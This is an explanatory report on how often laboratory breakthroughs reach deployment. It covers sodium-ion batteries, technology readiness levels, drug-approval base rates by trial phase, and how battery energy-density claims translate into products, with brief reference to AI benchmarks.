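# How often laboratory breakthroughs reach deployment, and what that implies for AI capability claims

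## What it means for a breakthrough to reach deployment

Companies and universities often announce technical breakthroughs, such as a compound that shrinks tumours in mice, a battery cell that stores more energy than its rivals, or an AI model with a record score on a difficult test. Some become products that people rely on, often after years, but many go no further than the announcement. Researchers have counted what became of past advances in medicine, energy and materials, and forecasters can use these counts to judge a new advance. People disagree about whether to be equally sceptical of AI results. Any such count depends on what "reaching deployment" means, and the phrase covers several different events.

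### A battery announcement from 2021

On July 29, 2021, the Chinese company CATL, the world's largest battery manufacturer, unveiled a sodium-ion battery. Sodium-ion batteries work like the lithium-ion ones in phones and electric cars, except that sodium ions move between the electrodes. Sodium ions are larger and strain the electrode materials more, which had long held the technology back. In a press release with "Latest Breakthrough Technology" in its title, CATL (2021) said the cell could store up to 160 watt-hours per kilogram and charge to 80% in 15 minutes. The company planned "a basic industrial chain" by 2023.

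Whether sodium-ion batteries then reached deployment depends on what counts as deployment. According to *Sodium-ion battery momentum grows, but challenges remain* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy technology, laboratories had worked on them since the early 1980s. The first sodium-ion storage system went into service in China in 2019, two years before CATL's announcement. If deployment means a first installation anywhere, the batteries had already reached it by then.

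Sodium-ion batteries reached deployment in late 2023, a little over two years after the announcement, if a first car counts. If deployment requires dependable use, with customers ordering in volume and running the batteries in ordinary service, 2026 is a better candidate. Li (2026), in *CATL turns sodium-ion batteries into lithium hedge for EVs and grid storage*, reported that CATL planned to put the batteries in 10,000 to 20,000 electric vehicles that year. In June 2026 CATL announced that its mass-production lines were running and that it would begin delivering storage systems to Chinese customers in September.

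If deployment means a large market share, sodium-ion batteries have not reached it. Sodium-ion output in 2025 was less than 1% of lithium-ion output. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) puts announced sodium-ion factory capacity for 2030 at about 7% of the lithium-ion capacity committed for that year. For sodium-ion to make up a fifth of all battery capacity by then, manufacturers would need to build more than three times what they have announced.

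So a forecaster who said "yes, within three years" in July 2021 was right about the first car but wrong about almost everything else. CATL's target is even harder to judge, because nobody defined a "basic industrial chain". In 2026 the IEA still described sodium-ion supply chains as far less developed than lithium-ion ones, which an optimist and a sceptic could each cite as support.

### Terms a forecaster needs

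A forecast's *endpoint* is the exact event that counts as deployment. "A carmaker sells a passenger car with sodium-ion cells, in any country, before 2024" is a good endpoint because two people reading the same news would agree on whether it had happened. They might disagree about whether "sodium-ion takes off" had happened, which makes it a poor endpoint.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the event happened. The IEA's catalogue now lists 640 energy technologies, and its analysts update the status of each one every year. The IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) reports that only 20% of the technologies in the catalogue that were already commercially available in 2020 have since progressed further. Here the reference class is energy technologies on sale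 in 2020, the endpoint is growing deployment in key markets, and the base rate over roughly five years is 20%. The base rate depends heavily on the choice of reference class.

*Attrition* is the loss of candidates between one stage and the next. If 100 laboratory cells lead to 20 pilot lines, and those lead to 4 factories, attrition is 80% at each stage and 96% overall. *Delay* is the time from announcement to endpoint among the candidates that get there. The average delay therefore leaves out the other 96 cells, and it can be short even when the chance of success is tiny.

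A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. One might consist of several hundred programming problems, each with an automatic test, and score a model by the percentage of tests it passes. Battery developers use cell tests in a roughly similar way. The research centre VTT measured 409 Wh/kg for a battery that the Finnish firm Donut Lab describes as solid-state, meaning that a solid replaces the usual liquid between the electrodes. Yet Lambert (2026), in *Donut Lab hits 409 Wh/kg in battery lab test*, found the battery in no production vehicle, months after the launch Donut Lab had promised for the first quarter of 2026. Even an exact measurement of the cell is only indirect evidence about the launch.

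*Adoption* is one person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and *diffusion* is its spread through a population. A taxi company that buys ten cars with sodium-ion batteries has adopted the technology. Diffusion is the rise in the share of all taxis that use it.

### Technology readiness levels

Engineers often describe how far along a technology is with a *technology readiness level*, or TRL. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version, which had seven levels, in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. NASA moved to nine levels in the 1990s, and industry widely adopted the scale. The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses a version for energy, described in its *Innovation Gaps*, that adds two levels for what happens after a product goes on sale. The NASA column below follows the definitions in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

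| TRL | NASA | IEA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles are known | Basic principles are known |
| 2 | A concept exists, without proof | A concept and an application exist |
| 3 | Analysis and experiment support the concept | The concept needs a prototype |
| 4 | Components work in the laboratory | An early prototype works in test conditions |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Components work in the conditions of use |
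| 6 | A prototype works under realistic conditions | A full-scale prototype works in the conditions of use |
| 7 | A prototype works in the actual operating environment | A pre-commercial demonstration works |
| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | A first commercial-scale unit operates in final form |
| 9 | The system succeeds in a real mission | The product is commercially available |
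| 10 | (none) | The product is commercial but needs further integration |
| 11 | (none) | Growth is predictable |

The two columns differ at the top level, TRL 9. NASA requires a record of successful operation in a mission, so the fuel cells that made electricity aboard the space shuttle were at TRL 9 whether or not anyone else bought one. The IEA requires a product on the market, though it may have hardly any buyers. A press release that puts a technology "at TRL 9" could mean either.

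Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are also not evenly spaced, and a technology's level alone doesn't show how likely it is to reach deployment or when. Estimating either requires counts of how many technologies move between levels. Of the almost 400 pre-commercial designs and components the IEA tracks, around 40% have moved up at least one level since 2020, compared with 20% of technologies at TRL 9. Only 3% of the technologies in the catalogue moved up two levels in five years. About 115 of the 640 entries are available but not deployed, and almost 80 of those have been at TRL 9 for more than five years.

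The IEA attributes this mostly to demand. A new product usually costs more than what it replaces, buyers may not value its advantages, such as low emissions, and regulators and lenders want to see a track record first. Analysts assign the levels by judgement, and five years is a short time for heavy equipment, so some of the 80% that have not moved will probably do so later. The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the failure rate, but it is better evidence that the step after "available" is slow, at least in energy.

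The battery chemist Jean-Marie Tarascon makes the same distinction in different words in *New Technologies*, the text of a 2022 talk. For Tarascon, an invention is a device that works, and an innovation is an invention that finds a market. His examples of the gap are the personal computer and the mobile phone. The technology for both existed well before anyone could interest the public in them.

### The curve of adoption

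Once a product does find buyers, its share of the market tends to follow an S-shaped curve: slow at first, then steep, then flat as the remaining non-users run out or refuse. A common formula for the curve is the logistic function,

share at time *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))),

where *K* is the ceiling, *m* is the date at which the product reaches half its ceiling, and *r* sets the speed. Take a ceiling of 100% and a speed of 0.5 per year. The product then needs about 4.8 years to go from 1% to 10%, and a further 8.8 years to go from 10% to 90%. A forecaster who picks "first sale" and one who picks "most of the market" can be well over a decade apart and agree about everything else.

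The early part of the curve gives little information about the ceiling. A product with a 1% share could be about to grow rapidly or could already be close to its maximum. Sodium-ion batteries are in this position now. The IEA expects them to suit short-range cars, delivery vans, two- and three-wheelers and stationary storage, because the best cells store up to 175 Wh/kg, against 205 for the cheaper type of lithium-ion battery. That suggests a ceiling well below the whole market, unless lithium becomes expensive or the cells improve substantially.

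The share also depends on what it is measured against. The IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year* gives the expected electric share of car sales in 2026. The IEA puts the electric share of all cars on the road at about 5%, since most drivers keep a car for years before replacing it. A forecast of "a fifth of cars" has therefore come true for sales but is a long way off for cars on the road. The sales figures also count plug-in hybrids as electric. Fully battery-powered cars made up 65% of electric sales in 2025, and at that proportion they would account for just under a fifth of all cars sold in 2026.

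### Whether and when

Every forecast of deployment contains two estimates, the chance that the technology ever reaches the endpoint and the time it will take if it does. The chance of reaching it by a given date is the chance of ever reaching it multiplied by the share of eventual successes that arrive by then.

Two people can give the same chance that a technology will be deployed within five years while disagreeing about whether it will ever be deployed and how soon. Suppose one gives it a 90% chance of eventual deployment but expects only a fifth of such successes to come within five years. The other gives it a 30% chance and expects three fifths of the successes to come by then. Both should forecast an 18% chance of deployment within five years. If that deadline passes without deployment, the second person should lower their estimate of eventual success far more than the first. Donut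 Lab's battery has already missed its launch date, which lowers the chance that it will ever launch by an amount that depends on how often late batteries eventually reach the market.

Published delays are easy to misread, partly because they are measured from different starting points. Tarascon gives five years for the transistor, from Bell Labs identifying the need to the invention in 1947, and adds that 20 to 30 years of basic research came before. The COVID-19 vaccine took one year, after 50 years of research. A forecaster working from an announcement should count from the announcement and leave out the decades of groundwork. The forecaster also should not treat that groundwork as proof that things will now go quickly.

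The other difficulty is that people tell these stories because they ended well. NASA's account of readiness levels features the chevron, the saw-toothed edge on some jet engine nozzles that reduces noise, which took about seven years to get from basic concept to commercial aircraft. One of the agency's managers called that rise "almost meteoric". The example shows how fast a successful idea can reach deployment, but not how many similar ideas never did.

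### Claims about a product and claims about a capability

The first sodium-ion car used cells from Hina, a Chinese manufacturer much smaller than CATL. According to the IEA, CATL was on its second generation of cells by the time it confirmed plans for commercial-scale deployment, to start in 2026. A 2021 prediction that "sodium-ion batteries will power a car on sale by the end of 2023" would have been right, but it would have been wrong if it had specified the cell CATL had just announced.

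The first of these is a claim about a *capability*, which any product may supply, including one that does not exist yet. The other is a claim about a *product*, meaning a particular cell, drug or AI model. An experimental drug can fail while a later compound succeeds against the same disease. A company can withdraw an AI model while its successor does the same job better. NASA's convention for readiness levels fits this distinction, since a major improvement to a technology at TRL 9 starts again at TRL 1 while the original stays at TRL 9.

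A claim that a capability will reach deployment is easier to fulfil than a claim about a single product, sometimes by a wide margin. Ten products with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds if their outcomes were independent, but that is a generous assumption. Every maker of sodium-ion cells, for example, faces the same shortfall in energy density and the same competition from cheap lithium-ion cells, so they are likely to struggle at the same time. When products share their main obstacle, the chance that at least one succeeds falls back towards the chance for a single product.

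Confusing the two kinds of claim causes errors in both directions. The failure rate of individual drugs makes it seem too unlikely that medicine will ever treat a disease, while a field's steady progress makes one company's prototype seem too likely to succeed. Donut Lab's trouble is weak evidence against solid-state batteries in general, which Toyota and BYD have both said they will put in cars by 2028. A capability claim needs a more precise endpoint because it doesn't specify who will deliver the capability or how well it will work. In its release, CATL also set a target of more than 200 Wh/kg for its next generation of cells. That generation has since arrived, but the best sodium-ion cells from any maker reach about 175 Wh/kg.

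### The order of work

Turning an announcement into a forecast takes seven steps, and the order matters because each step limits wishful choices in the next.

1. Fix the claim and the endpoint. Decide whether the claim concerns a product or a capability, then write down the event, the place and the deadline.
2. Choose the reference class before looking at its base rate. For CATL's cell, "new battery chemistries from large manufacturers" and "all promising laboratory cells" are both defensible and would give very different answers, so it is worth working through more than one.
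3. Take the count: how many cases entered the class, how many reached the endpoint, and over how many years.
4. Correct the count for failures that nobody recorded and for cases that are still in progress.
5. Add the delay, measured from the same kind of starting point as the announcement.
6. Adjust for the case. CATL's statement that factories can make sodium-ion cells on lithium-ion equipment is a reason to go above the base rate, and the low energy density is a reason to go below it. The base rate already includes many cases with encouraging details of their own, so the adjustment should usually be modest.
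7. Record the forecast with its date, and score it once the deadline passes. A simple score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a lower average over many forecasts is better.

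## Medicines: how many promising findings become treatments

Researchers have counted failures more carefully in medicine than in almost any other field. A company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new drug, and approvals are public and dated, so anyone can check years later which candidates were approved. Some counts start from a published article that promises a therapy. Others start when a drug enters human trials, after most laboratory ideas have dropped out. The rates mostly fall between 5% and 20%, and much of that variation comes from what the researchers chose to count.

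### From a published promise to a licence

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) examined articles published from 1979 to 1983 in six leading basic science journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*. It found 101 that clearly promised a new therapy or preventive treatment. By October 2002, 27 of these had led to a published randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or to a comparison. Nineteen had led to at least one trial with a favourable result. Five had led to a treatment licensed for clinical use, and doctors used only one of the five extensively.

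After two decades, 74 of the 101 findings had no published randomised trial, so for most of the findings the public record doesn't show whether they would have worked. Of the 19 findings that had a favourable trial, 14 still lacked a licence.

The researchers also found that if no human study had appeared within 10 to 12 years, one was unlikely to appear later. So a forecaster should put the chances of a twelve-year-old discovery that has never been tested in people well below the 5% that applied at publication.

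The best predictor of human testing was a link to industry. When one of an article's authors worked for a company, testing in humans came about eight times as fast. Ioannidis, one of the three researchers, argued in *Materializing research promises* (2004) that companies mostly develop ideas they were involved in from the start and seldom pick up independent academic work. Companies may also have assigned their staff to findings that were already closer to a product. Either way, a company scientist among the authors is a reason to forecast above the base rate.

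A larger collection of animal experiments gives the same figure. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* covers 281 therapies first tried in animals more than ten years earlier. Half reached some kind of human study, 40% reached a randomised trial, and 5% won approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Approval rates varied by disease. Only 1% of the 166 therapies for diseases of the circulatory system, including stroke, won approval, compared with roughly one in ten of the others. The rate for cancer was 20%, but that is based on just 15 therapies.

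### Cancer findings with "breakthrough" in the abstract

For *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?* (2021), Waters and Prasad searched the PubMed database for cancer articles from 1999 to 2009 with "highly promising", "groundbreaking", "landmark" or "breakthrough" in the title or abstract. They kept articles about treatment or prevention and excluded randomised trials, because they wanted claims that were still at an experimental stage. This left 88 articles making 70 distinct claims. By June 2020, therapies described in 17 of the articles (19%) had entered clinical practice, representing 12 of the 70 claims (17%).

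The cancer articles succeeded nearly four times as often as the basic science articles of 1979–83, at least partly because many described therapies that were already well into development. Waters and Prasad included reviews, commentaries and small human trials. Five of their 17 successes were published less than a year before the therapy was approved. One was a 2005 news item about a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer, and its title mentioned that FDA approval was expected. Without those five articles, 12 of 83 succeeded, or 14%.

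The same five articles lower the median delay. Waters and Prasad report a median of 4.4 years from claim to adoption and a maximum of 12.1. For the 12 articles published at least a year before adoption, the median is about 6.5 years. Both medians include only claims that led to adoption.

Waters and Prasad also matched claims to drugs generously. A 1999 article proposed using dendritic cells, a type of immune cell, against cancer in general, and they counted it as adopted because the FDA approved one such therapy, sipuleucel-T, for prostate cancer in 2010. This method is reasonable for scoring a capability claim but poor for scoring a claim about one laboratory's compound. Articles that reported industry funding were again more likely to lead to adopted therapies: 5 of 11 did, compared with 6 of the 59 that reported none.

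Adoption didn't always mean that patients lived longer. Nine of the 12 distinct approvals rested on a surrogate measure, which is quicker to observe than survival, such as how long a tumour goes without growing. Five of the 12 had shown a survival benefit, with a median gain of 2.8 months. A forecaster who predicted that each finding would help cancer patients live longer would have been right for 8 of the 88 articles, or 9%.

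### The clinical phases and their pass rates

Once a drug is ready to be tested in humans, it goes through a standard sequence of trials. In Phase I, researchers give it to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to find out whether it is safe and at what dose. In Phase II, they give it to patients and look for signs that it works. In Phase III, they run a large trial, usually comparing the drug with the standard treatment or a placebo, to establish whether it works. If the results are good, the company applies to the regulator for approval.

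A drug's *likelihood of approval* is the chance that it eventually wins approval after entering Phase I. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, estimated this from Citeline's Biomedtracker database, which contains 10,954 development programmes for 2014–23, each for one drug aimed at one disease. Multiplying the pass rates of the four stages gives the overall figure: 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, or 6.7%. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the same rates.

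| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 1,000 programmes | Chance of approval on entering the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 | 14% |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 | 50% |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 | 92% |

The last column matters most for reading the news. "Company begins human trials" and "company begins Phase III" can sound equally exciting in a press release, but a drug entering Phase III is more than seven times as likely to be approved as one entering human trials. By the time a company files for approval, the drug is very likely to get it.

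Phase II has the lowest pass rate, but in this period it no longer removed the most candidates. Of every 1,000 programmes, 933 failed, including 527 in Phase I and 341 in Phase II.

### Why the rate has fallen

Earlier studies using the same database put the likelihood of approval at 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021, compared with the latest 6.7%. The common rule that one drug in ten succeeds comes from the 10.4% figure. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) lists the pass rates behind that figure, which cover 2003 to 2011: 64% in Phase I, 32% in Phase II, 60% in Phase III and 83% at review. Most of the fall since then has come in Phase I. The Phase I decline alone would have lowered the overall likelihood from about 10% to 7.5%.

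Chancellor's explanation is partly reassuring. Companies now enrol patients in Phase I more often and look for early signs that the drug is working, so they can drop weak candidates before paying for larger trials. That would make failures happen earlier without adding to them. If this were the whole explanation, though, drugs that pass a stricter Phase I should do better in Phase II, but the Phase II success rate fell too. *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, from Citeline's parent company, Norstella, acknowledges that Phase I is still largely a test of safety and that early stopping doesn't fully account for the drop.

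The other explanations concern the drugs themselves. Companies may already have found the easier ones, and each new drug has to beat a longer list of existing treatments. Companies have also moved into diseases with poor records, such as Alzheimer's. Chancellor suggests that a falling success rate might even be welcome if it means companies are taking bigger risks, since they could raise it by making slight variations on existing drugs.

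A longer series makes the fall look less like a new crisis. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected 60 published estimates of the failure rate from 1963 to 2017. The average was about 90% in the 1960s, fell to about 80% in the 1980s and was back at 91% in the 2010s. The early estimates come from company surveys, often of fewer than 100 drugs, and the later ones overlap heavily, so the dip is less certain than it would be with 60 large, independent estimates. Several of the researchers work for organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing (the "NAMs" of the title), but the team registered its protocol before collecting the data. The series stops in 2017, well before the end of Citeline's latest period.

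Newer figures show no clear recovery. The health data company IQVIA calculates a composite success rate from the phases that companies complete each year. IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* puts this rate at 10.8% in 2023, the highest since 2018. IQVIA's method differs from Citeline's, so this figure doesn't contradict the 6.7%. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were unchanged from the year before, although small companies' AI-assisted drugs did unusually well in Phase I.

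Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) gives a higher figure, an average success rate of 42%, up from 31% in 2024. This rate is for single trials and covers only diseases with at least 25 positive trials. Selecting diseases by their number of successes inflates the average. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many drugs reach patients.

### Which disease it is for

The 6.7% average covers a roughly fourfold range across disease areas. Chancellor gives a likelihood of approval of 19.1% for drugs against blood disorders, 17.0% for skin conditions and 14.8% for metabolic diseases. The lowest rates are 5.3% for neurology, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. Drugs are more likely to be approved in areas where scientists understand the biology and have a trusted way to measure improvement. For example, it is easier to show that a drug has corrected a blood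 count than that it has slowed dementia.

Cancer drugs have a low success rate partly because many companies pursue the same target at once. Only the drugs that stand out have commercial prospects, so companies abandon many of the rest. Cancer also accounts for a growing share of all programmes, which explains part of the long decline in the overall average. A forecaster with a drug for a skin disease should therefore start from 17%.

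Of the cancer articles Waters and Prasad found, 19% led to an adopted therapy, yet a cancer drug that has already reached human trials has a 4.7% chance of approval. The earlier stage has the higher success rate because the two counts define success differently. Waters and Prasad scored capabilities, giving credit if any drug of the right kind was adopted, while Chancellor's count requires a particular drug to win approval for a particular cancer.

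### Counting drugs instead of programmes

Schuhmacher and colleagues used a simpler method. They counted every active ingredient that 18 of the largest drug companies had in trials between 2006 and 2022, and compared the total with the number of new drugs the FDA approved for those companies. The companies had 2,092 ingredients and 274 approvals, a rate of 13.1%. Schuhmacher and colleagues report the average of the companies' individual rates, 14.3%, which is about twice Citeline's rate.

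Part of the gap comes from what is counted. Suppose a company tests one drug against ten cancers and wins approval for one of them. Citeline would count one success in ten programmes (10%), while Schuhmacher and colleagues would count one approval for one ingredient (100%). Counting drugs also gives a higher rate for cancer. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* covers 261 such trials that began in the United States between 2007 and 2017. Of these, 27 (10.3%) had led to an approval, about double Citeline's rate for cancer programmes, and most of the remaining drugs were still in development or of unknown status.

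Schuhmacher and colleagues also wanted to avoid another weakness of multiplying phase rates. Companies increasingly merge two phases into one trial or skip a phase, and the method can't handle these drugs properly because it treats each phase as a separate step.

The choice of companies also pushes the rate up. Schuhmacher and colleagues picked firms that existed throughout the period and had a consistent record of successful research, which excluded any small company that closed when its only drug failed. Large firms also buy many of their drugs from smaller ones, and some of those drugs may have passed their riskiest trials before the sale.

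Approval rates for individual companies range from 8.1% at AbbVie to a reported 22.8% at Amgen. The Amgen figure looks like a mistake, because the counts in the same paper give Amgen 13 approvals from 95 ingredients, which is 13.7%. Correcting it would lower the average from 14.3% to 13.8%. The next highest rate, Novo Nordisk's 20.7%, comes from 6 approvals out of 29 ingredients, so one approval more or less would move it by over three points. These differences are weak evidence that one company is better than another at developing drugs.

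AbbVie ranks last because the count includes only a drug's first approval. The company sold nearly $200 billion worth of the anti-inflammatory drug Humira between 2002 and 2023 and won approval for it in eight adult and four childhood conditions. A rate of about 13% is the better starting point for estimating whether a large company's drug will win approval for any condition, while Citeline's rate for the disease area is better for estimating whether a drug will treat a particular disease.

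Approval does not guarantee wide use, and only one of the five licensed therapies was used extensively. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* follows 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011. Within a decade, only 49% had entered the top 3,000 products by sales, and fewer than a quarter had reached the top 1,000. Some of the others treat rare diseases, where low sales are not a sign of failure.

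### How long it takes

IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for all of clinical development in 2025. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, according to IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The 2025 figure matches the 2022 peak. At that pace, a drug that starts human trials at the end of 2026 and succeeds would win approval around the end of 2036, but the median can change by a year between reports, so it can't support a forecast to the nearest year.

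Much of the time goes on organising trials. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024, and the gaps between trials grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). IQVIA also publishes an index that combines success rates with the length and complexity of trials. The index improved from 10.9 in 2023 to 11.7 in 2024, but remained well below the 15 or more that was normal until 2019, according to IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025).

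The ten-year figure counts only from the start of human testing. Schuhmacher and colleagues give an average of 14 years from the initial idea to launch, and the time is longer still when measured from the first scientific description. A 2008 follow-up by Ioannidis's group, described in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, looked at treatments that had become famous through a study with at least 1,000 citations. The median gap between the first publication or patent on the substance and the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of cases ran from 14 to 44 years.

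The delay between a finding and a treatment depends heavily on which finding is counted as the start. The drug bevacizumab starves tumours by blocking the growth of new blood vessels, an idea the surgeon Judah Folkman proposed in 1971. The FDA approved it in February 2004, about 33 years later. One of the cancer articles in Waters and Prasad's sample, from 2003, is about this kind of therapy, and the delay from that article to the approval is five months.

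Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, reviewed 23 papers on the delay between medical research and its use. They could compare few of them, because researchers had measured the delay between different events, and they concluded that the figures were of limited use to people managing research. A forecaster can still use the figures with care, by assuming a delay of well over ten years from a result in mice and a much shorter one from the start of Phase III.

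### Why drugs fail in Phase II

Phase II is usually the first real test of whether a drug helps patients. Until then, its developers rely on a theory of the disease, experiments in cells and animals, and perhaps hints from a few Phase I participants. If the theory is wrong, the drug can act in the body exactly as intended and still not help. Filipova and colleagues found that companies attributed about 77% of clinical failures to biological causes, mostly that the drug did not work or was not safe. The other failures had commercial, strategic or undisclosed causes.

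Chance also plays a large part, because small early trials produce many false leads. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) gives the arithmetic. Suppose researchers run a small trial of each of 1,100 treatments, of which 100 work, and each trial has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. They will pick out 20 of the 100 that work. At the usual 5% statistical threshold, 50 of the 1,000 useless treatments will also look effective by luck. So 70 treatments look promising, but only 20 of them, just over 28%, work. This assumes unbiased trials, and bias would lower the share.

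Researchers follow up the most impressive results, which are also the most likely to owe something to luck. On retesting, the effects tend to shrink, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*. It affects even the most influential studies. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) examined 45 clinical studies with more than 1,000 citations each that had claimed a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven of them and found weaker effects for another seven.

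Companies also have a financial reason to be strict in Phase II, since it is their last chance to stop before the far more expensive Phase III trials. A company may drop a drug that works moderately well because a competitor's works better. This counts as a failure in the table above, though patients with the disease may lose little.

### Failure as the price of exploration

In *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure* (2015), the philosopher Alex John London and the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argue that the failure of most drug candidates does not show that the industry is bad at choosing them. They compare drug development to exploring a huge landscape of possible compounds, doses, diseases and treatment schedules. Running many small, cheap studies covers more of the landscape than running a few large ones, but it also produces more false leads, which later trials must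 eliminate. A developer could cut the failure rate by testing every idea more thoroughly before moving on, but would then test fewer ideas and might find fewer drugs.

According to one ethical argument, doctors running large trials may randomly assign seriously ill patients to one of two treatments only if experts are genuinely uncertain which is better. If that uncertainty is well founded, new treatments should beat old ones about half the time, which roughly matches the 55% pass rate in Phase III. A rate near 100% would mean that companies were withholding treatments from the comparison group when they already had good reason to think those treatments worked.

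London and Kimmelman add that a failed drug can still be informative. The failure may show that a theory of the disease is wrong, which spares other companies the same mistake. It may also show that a dose is too high or that a group of patients is too sick to benefit. For that reason, they are wary of approving drugs after early trials only. Doing so would put more drugs on the market, but some of the promising early effects would later shrink or vanish, and patients would bear the consequences.

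This defence works only if developers choose sensibly among the candidates, and in some fields they don't seem to. Ioannidis (2006) describes a review of 1,026 treatments for acute stroke that researchers had tried in animals. The treatments that went on to human testing had reduced brain damage in the animals by about as much as those that didn't, so the animal results apparently had little influence on which ones went forward.

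Filipova and colleagues conclude from the 77% of failures with biological causes that animal tests predict human responses poorly and that companies need better methods. The percentage alone can't establish this. London and Kimmelman would also expect most failures to be biological, because the purpose of the trials is to find out what works in humans. A company that changed how it selects drugs and then failed less often would be better evidence. AstraZeneca may be an example. Filipova and colleagues found that only 78% of the 102 drugs it had in trials between 2012 and 2016 failed, against about 91% across the industry. Chancellor credits the company's strict selection criteria. Yet over the longer period that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied, AstraZeneca's approval rate was 13.2%, slightly below the average for large firms.

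London and Kimmelman also accept that some failures are waste, such as trials that recruit too few patients or have a fatal design flaw. Even a well-run failure benefits other researchers only if they can read about it. Kimmelman and co-workers looked at drugs that reached Phase III but were never licensed, and found published results for only 37% of the trials. Companies have reasons to keep such results private, since competitors can exploit them and investors may be alarmed. London and Kimmelman suggest that public funders hold back the last instalment of a grant until the researchers have released all their data.

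## Batteries: from laboratory cell to mass production

There is no public record of new batteries like the one researchers use to count drug approvals, because companies can sell a new chemistry without a similar licence and nobody has to register a laboratory cell before testing it. Forecasters rely instead on the histories of a few battery types, companies' own deadlines, and two collections of energy technologies, one of which deliberately excludes failures.

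### What a record cell leaves out

Researchers often test new battery materials in a coin cell, a sealed metal button like a wristwatch battery. The case weighs far more than the materials being tested, so researchers usually divide the energy by the mass of the active materials alone, which store the charge. The mass of a car's cell also includes metal foils that collect the current, a separator that keeps the electrodes apart, an electrolyte that the ions travel through, and a casing. Suppose a pair of electrode materials stores 600 Wh/kg, counting only the active materials. If those materials make up half the mass of a finished cell, the cell stores 300 Wh/kg. If cells make up 70% of the mass of the car's battery pack, the pack stores 210 Wh/kg.

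*Battery metrics*, a battery researcher's post on lacey.se, gives a well-known example of confusing the energy density of a battery's reacting chemicals with that of a complete cell. The reaction between lithium and oxygen could in theory release about 3,500 Wh/kg, but that figure covers only the reacting chemicals, whereas the 270 Wh/kg or so of a good lithium-ion battery covers the complete cell. A working lithium-oxygen battery would probably also need its own oxygen tank, because a cell using ordinary air would have to tolerate water and carbon dioxide.

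No fixed divisor corrects for this, because the right one depends on the chemistry, as the same post shows. Some researchers divide the theoretical figure by four, but for lithium iron phosphate (LFP), the cheaper type of lithium-ion battery, the divisor from theory to a whole pack is now below three. LFP cells are less likely to overheat, so engineers can pack them together tightly. LFP packs therefore compete with packs made from nickel-based materials, which have about twice the theoretical energy density.

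Energy density also trades off against other properties, so a cell can set a record for one property and be unsellable because of another. A thicker coating of active material stores more energy per kilogram, because the foil beneath it makes up a smaller share of the mass, but ions take longer to cross the coating and the cell charges more slowly. Silicon holds far more lithium than the usual graphite, but it swells and tends to fall apart, which shortens the cell's *cycle life*, the number of times it can charge and discharge before it wears out.

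Buyers don't always want the most energy-dense cell. According to the IEA, the best nickel-based cells store 265 Wh/kg, compared with 205 for LFP, but LFP made up over 55% of the electric-vehicle batteries deployed in 2025. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average price that year at $81 per kilowatt-hour for LFP packs and $128 for nickel-based packs, as reported in Joule Post's *Sodium-Ion Batteries Hit 175 Wh/kg and 10,000 Cycles* (2026).

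### From one good cell to a working factory

In February 2012 the head of ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds high-risk energy research, announced that a start-up called Envia had built a cell storing twice as much energy as a conventional one. The agency expected it to halve the cost of a battery pack that could power a car from Washington to New York on one charge, from $30,000 to $15,000. Within months General Motors had licensed the technology, but its engineers couldn't reproduce Envia's results, and the deal collapsed the following year. MIT Technology Review's *Why We Don't Have Battery Breakthroughs* (2015) tells the story, drawing on Steve LeVine's book *The Powerhouse*.

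Envia had combined two experimental electrodes. The voltage of one drifted until the cell was unusable, and the other, made with silicon, tended to disintegrate. Envia found a mix of coatings that seemed to steady the voltage, but its co-founder didn't know why the mix worked and lacked the instruments to find out. Envia's record may have depended on a contaminant in one batch of material.

Tesla and its supplier Panasonic did better with small changes. Between 2008 and 2015 they roughly halved the cost of Tesla's packs and raised the storage capacity by about 60%, without radically changing the chemistry. The material behind Envia's failed electrode did prove useful. By 2015 manufacturers were finding that it could store more energy at lower voltages without the same trouble. A 2012 forecast that Envia's cell would succeed would have been wrong, though a similar forecast for the material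 might have come partly true.

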